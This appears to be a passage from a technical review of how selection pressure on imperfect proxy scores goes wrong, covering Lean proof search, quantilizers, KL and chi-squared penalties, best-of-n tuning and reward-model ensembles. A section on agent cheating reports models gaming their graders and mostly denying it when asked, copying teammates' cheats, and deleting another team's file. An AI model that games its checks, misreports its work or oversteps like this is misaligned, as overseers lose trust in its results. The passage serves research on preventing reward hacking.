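Whether this counts as a decline depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If a wrong program is no worse than no program, more attempts never hurt, but they can't raise the success rate above 25 per cent. If a wrong program does more than a third as much harm as a correct one does good, every extra attempt makes the expected result worse. Better tests would help much more than further sampling. Cutting $q$ to 0.1 per cent would raise the share of correct programs from 25 to 91 per cent.

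Searches for mathematical constructions use more informative scores. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps those that score well. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes AlphaEvolve's goal as an argmax over programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best constructions known and improved several.

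These successes of wide search required careful design of the verifier, the program that scores each construction. Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of verifier strongly affected the quality of the results, and that a cleverly designed one was key to finding anything new.

Even a flawless verifier may not measure everything the mathematician wants to know. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a search for circles. Its verifier rejects malformed output, computes the radius and returns it as the score. That score leaves little to exploit if the aim is a large radius. But sometimes the aim is a method that works for every size of problem, and the verifier can test only finitely many sizes. A program that does well on every size tested suggests a theorem, which people then have to prove.

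### How often current agents cheat

AI agents that write code and run commands can often see or even change the method for grading their work. Exploiting a flaw in that method instead of doing the task is called *reward hacking*. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

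In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest rate, 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

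These figures measure how readily an agent exploits a flaw. They can't show what happens as search gets stronger, because Gray Swan did not vary the number of attempts per task, pick the highest-scoring attempt or track true performance as pressure increased. The differences between models probably have more to do with how their developers trained them than with how many options they considered. The benchmark also counts some behaviour, such as deleting another team's file, that need not involve a misleading score.

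A low rate of cheating in single runs can matter in a wide search. If every run had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, there would be a 55 per cent chance that at least one of 100 runs cheated. A system that kept only the highest-scoring run might then pick a cheating run. But the 0.8 per cent is an average over 25 scenarios, which doesn't justify this calculation for any particular task. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have the same average.

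Agents that work together may not be independent either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. Most copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected".

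Vaid found that in networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one. In such a team, one discovery can make a rare exploit common, so exploits could spread faster than the formula for independent draws predicts. The same would apply to an evolutionary search that builds on its best candidates so far. Vaid measured how many agents cheated, but not how good the team's final answer was.

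All these rates depend on someone noticing the cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that investigators usually rely on human inspection or a language model's judgement, and both can be wrong. Efroni's benchmark instead plants known exploits in ordinary coding tasks, so a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count reliable for the planted exploits, but an agent could still find others.

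NIST, the US standards agency, warns that cheating may become a larger problem if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. In Gray Swan's results, Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so the rate doesn't necessarily rise with each generation. The results don't show whether the remaining cheats are harder to detect.

### Why proof search can be so wide

Formal mathematics is the best case for an enormous search. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs. A small program at its core checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, regardless of how elegant or convincing the proof looks. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted the announcement of a Lean proof, produced with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

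The resampling formula shows why such a search is safe. If the checker has no bugs, no invalid proof passes, so $q$ is 0 and $p/(p+q)$ is 1, however small $p$ is. If only one attempt in a billion is a valid proof, the search will take a long time, but whatever it returns will still be a valid proof. The second of the five premises is false here, because the option space contains no invalid proofs that the checker accepts, however many options are added.

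If the checker has a bug, a wide search might find it. A small core program is easier for people to inspect.

The checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches what its author meant. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers $x$, $y$ and $z$ satisfy $x^n + y^n = z^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose somebody writes the theorem in Lean but forgets to exclude zero. A search for a proof or a disproof would soon return $0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3$. Lean would correctly accept this as a disproof of the mistaken statement, but it doesn't disprove Fermat's Last Theorem.

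Errors in stating a theorem formally can be subtle. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion from them. A search for any proof that Lean accepts can exploit these errors, and a mistaken statement is often easier to prove than the intended one.

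For a famous conjecture this risk is manageable. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of a certain function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of one half. Mathematicians can check once that the Lean version matches this statement and its definitions, and that check covers every proof a search might produce. An evaluator of plans or essays, by contrast, has to be right about each new candidate.

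Software is harder because its requirements are longer and easier to leave incomplete. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. The formal specification is itself a proxy here, and checking the proof can't reveal its proxy error.

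*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* notes that this kind of discovery works only in fields that have evaluators. Proofs, algorithms and some engineering problems have them, but a plan to reorganise a hospital does not.

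## Limiting how hard the search selects

A developer who can't fully check every option can still keep the search away from options whose scores are most likely to be wrong. One family of methods leaves the proxy unchanged and limits how far selection can shift the choice away from the base distribution.

### Choosing at random from the top fraction

In 2015 the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, which chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of taking the single best one. It ranks the options by proxy score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution, and draws one of the kept options in proportion to their base probabilities. With $q = 1$ it samples from the base distribution, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches argmax.

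Taylor's main result concerns harms that the proxy doesn't count. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an AI that trades shares for profit, regardless of whether it crashes the market. Suppose the base distribution consists of trades that people would make, and one in a million of these causes a crash. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ then causes a crash with at most one trade in 10,000.

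The proof takes one line. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of option $a$, $\pi_0$ the base distribution and $Q$ the quantilizer's distribution. Keeping only the top fraction $q$ multiplies an option's probability by at most $1/q$, so

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,E_{\pi_0}[c].$$

The number of options does not appear in this bound, so it holds for $10^{940}$ texts as well as for three.

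In the earlier example with a good answer, a mediocre one and an exploit, setting $q = 0.5$ keeps the top half of the base distribution, which contains the exploit and most of the good answer's probability. The exploit's probability doubles to 4 per cent. The good answer is on the boundary, so it gets the other 96 per cent under the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which gives boundary options whatever probability is left over.

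| $q$ | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value | Limit on hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 | 1 × base |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 | 2 × base |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 | 10 × base |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.70 | 20 × base |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 | 50 × base |

A language model's developer can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 100 answers and picking at random from the ten with the highest scores. Best-of-$n$ is the extreme version, which keeps only the highest-scoring of $n$ draws. It is guaranteed to make no answer more than $n$ times as likely as it is in a single draw. Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with $q = 0.1$ both limit the increase to a factor of ten, but on a scale from 0 to 1, the quantilizer's choice has an average rank of 0.95, compared with 0.91 for best-of-10.

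### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

If a rule makes some option more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the base distribution, and all the hidden cost lies in that option, the expected cost also rises by a factor of more than $1/q$. A designer who knows nothing about where the costs lie must therefore keep every option's probability at or below $\pi_0(a)/q$ to match Taylor's guarantee. Among the rules that do so, the quantilizer has the highest average score, because it raises the top-scoring options to that cap and gives the rest no probability. *When to use quantilization*, an essay on Taylor's results, says the same requirement also rules out maximising a mixture of the score and closeness to human behaviour, since such an agent tends to settle on one fixed action, which could carry unlimited hidden cost.

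The best value of $q$ depends on the average hidden cost of the base distribution. Suppose this cost is at most 0.005 and proxy scores are evenly distributed between 0 and 1. A quantilizer's average score is then $1 - q/2$, and after subtracting the largest possible hidden cost, its true value is at least

$$1 - \frac{q}{2} - \frac{0.005}{q}.$$

This guaranteed value is 0.495 at $q = 1$ and peaks at 0.90 at $q = 0.1$. It falls back to 0.495 at $q = 0.01$ and to −4 at $q = 0.001$. Demski and Garrabrant consider quantilizers risky for this reason. Lowering $q$ seems to improve performance, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning.

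### Where the guarantee runs out

A quantilizer depends heavily on its base distribution. If every possible text is equally likely, almost all of the top 1 per cent is still gibberish. If the base distribution would produce a brilliant plan once in a billion draws, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ produces it at most once in 10 million draws. The method can make good behaviour more common, but it can't reliably find solutions that the base distribution almost never produces.

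The base distribution can also change in response to the selection. In the comments under *When to use quantilization*, a reader gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. A reply considers picking a teacher for a new class at random from those above some performance threshold. This works best if the amount of inflated performance is fixed, but all the teachers might exploit the measure as far as they can, and then nothing limits the inflation.

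Even a fixed base distribution is a problem if it already includes disastrous actions. If one in 1,000 actions drawn from it is disastrous, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ may choose a disastrous action 10 per cent of the time, and one with $q = 0.001$ may do so every time.

Repetition weakens the guarantee further. An agent that quantilizes independently at each of ten steps, with $q = 0.1$, can make a particular sequence of actions $10^{10}$ times as likely, so a sequence that people would take once in 10 billion attempts could become certain. If the harm from each step depends only on that step, the total rises at most tenfold, so the larger factor matters for disasters that require a particular combination of steps. Quantilizing once over whole ten-step plans would restore the tenfold limit, but it would give the agent much less influence over the result.

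*When to use quantilization* examines what designers would have to know about the part of true value that the score omits. Quantilizing is the best policy if that part can make an action much worse than its score but not much better, and if the average harm it does under the base distribution is limited. If it can make any action only slightly worse, argmax may be better. If actions can be either far better or far worse than their scores, only sampling from the base distribution itself gives any guarantee. For example, if half the actions have a hidden benefit of a million and the other half a hidden loss of a million, these effects average zero under the base distribution, but a quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ might choose only from the harmful half.

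A real task would therefore have to meet four conditions:

- Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough.
- Everything important is in either the score or the demonstrations.
- The system doesn't reduce the frequency of rare, enormous benefits that nobody scored.
- Scores vary enough to make departing from imitation worthwhile.

The essay leaves open whether any important task meets all four.

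Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI answers that a quantilizer will rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be very unusual under the base distribution. This is reassuring if the quantilizer imitates a travel agent, but less so if it imitates a programmer who writes optimisation software every day.

A *satisficer*, which accepts any option above a threshold, lacks even the basic guarantee. In the three-answer example, a threshold of 0.6 admits both the good answer and the exploit, and the rule doesn't specify which to return. A satisficer could also build a maximiser, if that is an effective way to pass the threshold. Kwa and colleagues consider a satisficer that picks an acceptable action at random. If it picks according to the base probabilities, it is a quantilizer whose designer has set the threshold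 instead of $q$. If only one option in a million passes, the hidden cost can rise by a factor of a million.

### Penalising distance from the base distribution

Developers who train a language model against a reward model commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then tries to maximise

$$E_\pi[r] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $r$ is the proxy score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the optimum, define

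$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $\pi_0 = Z \pi^* e^{-r/\beta}$ into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the softmax rule with temperature $\beta$, weighted by the base probabilities. In the three-answer example it gives these results.

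| $\beta$ | Chance of the exploit | Average true value | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.55 | 2.30 |

Unlike a quantilizer, this policy responds to the size of the scores. If the evaluator gave the exploit a score of 1.64 instead of 0.64, the quantilizer would behave as before, because the ranking would be the same. But with $\beta = 0.02$, the penalised policy would return the exploit almost every time.

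### Heavy tails defeat the penalty

Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores are heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It does this by producing extreme scores slightly more often. Suppose the probability of a score above $x$ is $x^{-3}$, and a policy raises the probability of scores above some level $t$ to $10/t$. Scores above $t$ average $1.5t$, so the average score rises by about 15 whatever $t$ is. But the divergence falls from 1.06 nats at $t = 100$ to 0.15 at $t = 1{,}000$ and 0.0003 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. If scores are normally distributed instead, raising the average by 15 standard deviations takes at least 112 nats.

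If the extreme scores come from independent errors, true value hardly changes. In that case, the policy produces an extreme output about once in 100,000 outputs and otherwise behaves like the base model. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and training may not find them.

The result is much better if value and error are independent and both have light tails. The factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ then splits into $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$, so for a given $\beta$, true value rises exactly as much as it would with a perfect evaluator. The error only increases the divergence. If true value is unbounded above, it grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

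To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, but the larger model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. The researchers also used an automatic attack to look for texts with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these texts 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats but gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

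This is mildly reassuring about those two models. But the attack searched a tiny part of a space with more than $10^{2000}$ texts, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Gao and colleagues still saw the gold score fall in their experiments, and Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that depend on quality. Future rewards may also have heavier tails. For example, trading profits are heavy-tailed, and capping them would make a trading agent indifferent to very large gains and losses.

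### When the base model only imitates people

A KL penalty keeps an agent close to its base model, but the base model is usually an imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can stay close to the imitation while doing things no person would do. Suppose people never press a certain button, but the imitator's uncertainty about this leads it to press the button 0.5 per cent of the time. An agent that also presses it 0.5 per cent of the time has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite divergence from the people.

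Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. For each hypothesis there is a slightly longer one in which people behave the same way until some event that has never happened before, and then follow a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Both fit the past equally well. If the second takes 20 more bits to write down, the imitator gives it about a millionth as much weight. An agent that waits for the event and then switches to that policy has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it runs.

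The penalty depends on how simple the event and the reward function are, but not on how safely the people behaved. More training data helps only by making simple new events rarer, which happens extremely slowly.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student, and an agent trained from the same model played a teacher. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and its empty replies counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. Later silences used little of it, because the base model assigned a high probability to the pattern continuing.

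With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently. That budget allows a policy to always produce a behaviour that the base model produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student who says "I didn't want to bother you." GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model above the 10-nat teacher in 85 per cent of comparisons and above the 20-nat teacher in 89 per cent.

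When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the teacher was silent for at least as large a share of the time as in the shorter ones. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence, not the average per token. Even an average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 2,000 tokens.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily redirect an imitator towards simple behaviour. It doesn't show that highly rewarded behaviour is generally simple, and no real model is an ideal Bayesian imitator.

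Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base policy, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If three such models give an action probabilities of 5, 1 and 0 per cent, the policy never takes it. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help the rest of the time. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, a penalty for departing from this policy is at least as strict as one for departing from the real demonstrator. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the policy for a large model.

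### Chi-squared penalties

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the factor by which selection has made each option more likely. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the factor itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = E_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right] - 1.$$

A chi-squared penalty penalizes rare exploits much more heavily than a KL penalty does. In the earlier example, where an exploit's probability rises from one in a million to 1 per cent, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

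Limiting $\chi^2$ also limits the damage from unbounded errors. If errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ under the base distribution, selection can change the average error by at most $\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Suppose the exploit's score is a million too high and all the other scores are correct. Then $\sigma$ is about 1,000 and the bound is about 10,000, which is also the actual change in the average. This bound requires $\sigma$ to be finite, so it fails for the heaviest tails.

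Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use this property to guarantee an improvement in true reward. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. If a new policy raises the proxy by $g$ standard deviations, it raises the true reward by at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 2 and a chi-squared divergence of 9, the true gain is at least 0.77. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives a negative number and guarantees nothing.

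The divergence here compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. A penalty that compares only their actions can miss changes that build up over time. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the price of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the original, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can give a guarantee like theirs.

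They compared penalties in five tasks. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
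| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the original. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed, and the AI-controlled cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely. In glucose control, most of the improvement came from comparing visits instead of actions, since a KL penalty on visits reached −48.9. For the language model, where the two comparisons are equivalent, chi-squared was better than KL by less than the variation between runs.

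These are also the best results for each penalty, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried each one at a range of strengths and reported the strength with the highest true reward. A developer with only a proxy could not choose the strength this way.

### A pessimistic alternative to best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply a chi-squared penalty when a model answers, without retraining it. They first show why best-of-n is hard to tune. Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical size of the evaluator's error on ordinary answers. Let $C$ measure how much more often an ideal policy gives its answers than the base model does, so that $C = 10$ if a tenth of the base model's answers are correct. Apart from constants and logarithms, the guaranteed shortfall from the ideal is

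$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term is the risk of drawing no good answer, and the second is the risk of picking an overrated one. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, both risks equal 0.1 at about 100 draws.

Their alternative multiplies the base probability of each answer by

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{r(x)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is a cut-off chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Answers below the cut-off disappear, and above it the factor grows in proportion to the score instead of exponentially. In practice the algorithm draws $n$ answers to estimate the cut-off and then accepts or rejects answers at random with the right probabilities. The corresponding shortfall is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, or 0.03 in the example, which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor. Drawing more answers doesn't weaken this guarantee, because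 $\beta$ controls the pressure and $n$ only affects how accurately the algorithm follows the formula.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with the small language model Phi-3-Mini, using up to 8,192 answers per question. On school mathematics with the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent compared with a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With a stronger reward model, both raised it by about 12 per cent. Across three sets of questions and four reward models, the pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of 12 cases, though many of the differences were too small to be reliable. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best $\beta$ in each case but left $n$ at 8,192.

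The method treats an answer's rarity as a sign that its score may be wrong, but it does not estimate how uncertain the evaluator is about that answer.

### Softer selection and a tuned number of draws

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a simpler change. Instead of always returning the best of $n$ draws, it picks one of them with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is a temperature. As $n$ grows, the result approaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. For scores between 0 and 1, the remaining divergence is at most

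$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\lambda}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and 1,000 draws, this is under 0.04 nats. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the same accuracy requires about 150,000 draws. In the three-answer example, soft best-of-n with 100 draws and $\lambda = 0.02$ achieves an average true value of about 0.85, compared with 0.47 for ordinary best-of-100. Like any softmax rule, soft best-of-n gives little protection against an exploit with an enormous score.

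Khalaf and colleagues offer a method called HedgeTune for choosing $n$ or the temperature. The developer collects true scores for a sample of answers once, records how true value changes along the proxy ranking, and calculates the setting at which average true value stops rising. In their earlier example, where true value at rank $u$ is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, the average with $n$ draws is proportional to

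$$\frac{n}{(n+12)(n+13)}.$$

This peaks at $\sqrt{156}$, about 12.5, and 12 and 13 draws do equally well.

Khalaf and colleagues ran a test in which they deliberately reversed part of the proxy's ranking. With about 50 draws or more, tuning the temperature gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, even when they had reversed only the top 5 per cent of the ranking. With trained proxies, tuning found the peak in true reward when there was one. When the proxy was misleading throughout, the best setting was no selection.

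### Knowing where to stop

In the three-answer example, the best possible average true value is 0.844 for best-of-n, 0.862 with a KL penalty, 0.878 with the chi-squared rule of Huang and colleagues, and 0.880 for a quantilizer. All four fall to 0.4 when they select too hard, so choosing the right setting matters far more than choosing between the methods. The proxy score can't be used to find the right setting, because it keeps rising after the true value peaks.

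HedgeTune needs true scores, which might come from people or from an evaluator too resource-intensive to run on every answer. The sample of answers with true scores may also miss rare exploits.

A sample with no exploits still supports a rough limit on $n$. If a developer checks $m$ random answers and finds no exploit, the exploits' share of the base distribution is probably below $3/m$, because a larger share would produce at least one exploit in at least 95 per cent of such samples. Best-of-n then returns an exploit with probability at most about $3n/m$. After 10,000 checks that find no exploit, the risk for best-of-100 is at most about 3 per cent. Reducing that risk to one in a million would take 300 million such checks, and the checker would have to recognise every exploit.

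Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of training comparisons, because a faster increase risks overoptimisation. This rule only describes how the budget should grow, so a developer still needs true scores to find the peak for a particular proxy. A developer can instead use Laidlaw and colleagues' formula to stop once the guaranteed gain no longer rises, but this requires the correlation between proxy and true reward.

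Karwowski and colleagues base an early-stopping rule on their geometric account. If the proxy's direction differs from the true reward's direction by at most 45 degrees, the rule stops the optimiser when its path turns more than 45 degrees away from the proxy's direction. But in about four-fifths of their experiments true reward never fell, so this cautious rule would often stop a search that was still improving.

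The right amount of selection pressure also varies from one question to the next. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know the safe number of draws for each prompt. A setting that works well on average can be too weak for questions the evaluator scores accurately and too strong for those where its errors are easy to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when a quantilizing agent could adjust its threshold as it interacts with the world. To do this safely, the agent would need evidence of true value besides the score it is trying to raise.

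## Making the objective conservative

Instead of selecting less hard, a developer can keep taking the argmax but lower the score of any option that the evaluator may have misjudged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of how developers train language models on people's preferences, gives a general form for the adjusted score:

$$L(x) = r(x) - \lambda\,u(x).$$

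*Pessimism* selects the option $x$ that maximizes $r(x) - \lambda u(x)$, where $r(x)$ is the option's proxy score, $u(x)$ estimates how uncertain that score is, and $\lambda$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. It goes further than Bayesian shrinkage, which only moves each score to the option's expected true value.

In the earlier example with three answers, the exploit scores 0.64 and the good answer 0.62, so a penalty above 0.02 on the exploit alone makes the good answer win. Best-of-10 then has an average true value of 0.90 instead of 0.81, and further draws no longer lower it. None of the methods that limit selection got above 0.88, but this comparison favors the penalty because it assumes that the developer knows which answer is suspect.

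Penalising the third answer only for being rare can also do harm. Suppose that answer were brilliant and worth 1.0, with the same score and the same base probability of 2 per cent. The search would again switch to the good answer, which is worth 0.1 less. A penalty on unfamiliar moves might also have stopped AlphaGo from playing its famous move against Lee Sedol.

### What a lower bound guarantees

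Suppose $L(x)$ never exceeds the true value $V(x)$. Let $\hat x$ be the option with the highest $L$ and $x^*$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V(\hat x) \;\ge\; L(\hat x) \;\ge\; L(x^*).$$

The chosen option is worth at least its adjusted score, so it never turns out worse than that score predicted. Compared with picking the best option $x^*$, the chooser loses at most $V(x^*) - L(x^*)$, the amount by which the adjusted score underrates $x^*$. If the evaluator's error on each option $x$ is at most $u(x)$, and the developer subtracts $u(x)$ from the evaluator's score, the loss is at most $2u(x^*)$. Errors on other options don't raise this limit, however large they are, as long as $u$ covers them. The limit also doesn't depend on the number of options, so it holds even for exhaustive search.

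It is hard to find a bound that holds for every option at once. Suppose the errors are independent and normal, and the developer knows each option's standard deviation. To be 95 per cent sure that no option is worth less than its adjusted score, the developer must lower each score by 1.6 standard deviations when there is one option, 3.9 when there are 1,000 and 5.3 when there are a million. For $10^{940}$ texts the figure is about 66, and nobody knows how real errors are distributed that far from the mean.

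A penalty too small for a full guarantee can still help a lot. In Turner's raffle, the standard deviation is 1 for the book's estimate and 4 for each widget's, so subtracting $\lambda$ standard deviations from every estimate lowers the widgets' estimates more than the book's. The figures below again assume that the book's estimate is exactly 10 before the subtraction.

| Standard deviations subtracted | Widgets needed for an even chance that one beats the book |
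|---|---|
| 0 | 57 |
| 1 | 513 |
| 2 | 7,800 |
| 3 | 204,000 |

The raffle winner knows how noisy each estimate is. A developer with a reward model has to estimate this.

### Asking several evaluators

One way to make the objective conservative is to train several reward models and see where they disagree. Suppose five models score two answers, one sound and one an exploit. All five score the sound answer 0.8. Four score the exploit 0, but the fifth has a flaw and scores it 5.

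| How the developer combines the scores | Exploit | Sound answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average minus half the variance | −1.0 | 0.8 |

The average picks the exploit because one large mistake outweighs four correct scores, while the other two rules reject it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate a single formula,

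$$-\beta \ln E\!\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

where the expectation runs over the models' scores. When $\beta$ is very large this is the average, and as $\beta$ goes to zero it becomes the lowest score. Between these extremes it is roughly the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. For the exploit, the full formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 0.22. The variance rule gives −1.0, which is lower than any of the five scores, so it can be harsher than assuming the worst.

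Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested these rules in a version of Gao and colleagues' experiment. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters to represent true value, and trained sets of five smaller models on its choices, using the same data but different random seeds. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the choices, because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

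With best-of-n, the two pessimistic rules showed no overoptimisation up to 12,500 draws, the widest search in the experiment. The plain average overoptimised when the choices were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score compared with a single reward model, by about 30 per cent with clean choices and up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The pessimistic rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong to prevent overoptimisation, which lowered the final score considerably.

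### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement between models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, both with a standard deviation of 1. A single model's error then has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging five models reduces it to 1.10, but no number of models can reduce it below 1, because averaging leaves the shared part unchanged. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a corresponding result for training. As the ensemble grows, the trained model approaches the one that is best according to the average reward model, which keeps any bias its members share.

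Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (*Helping or Herding?*, 2023) looked for such errors in reward models trained on real human judgements. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and turned each one into five reward models, changing only the random seeds. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary answers. Those of the largest size predicted people's choices between summaries 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time.

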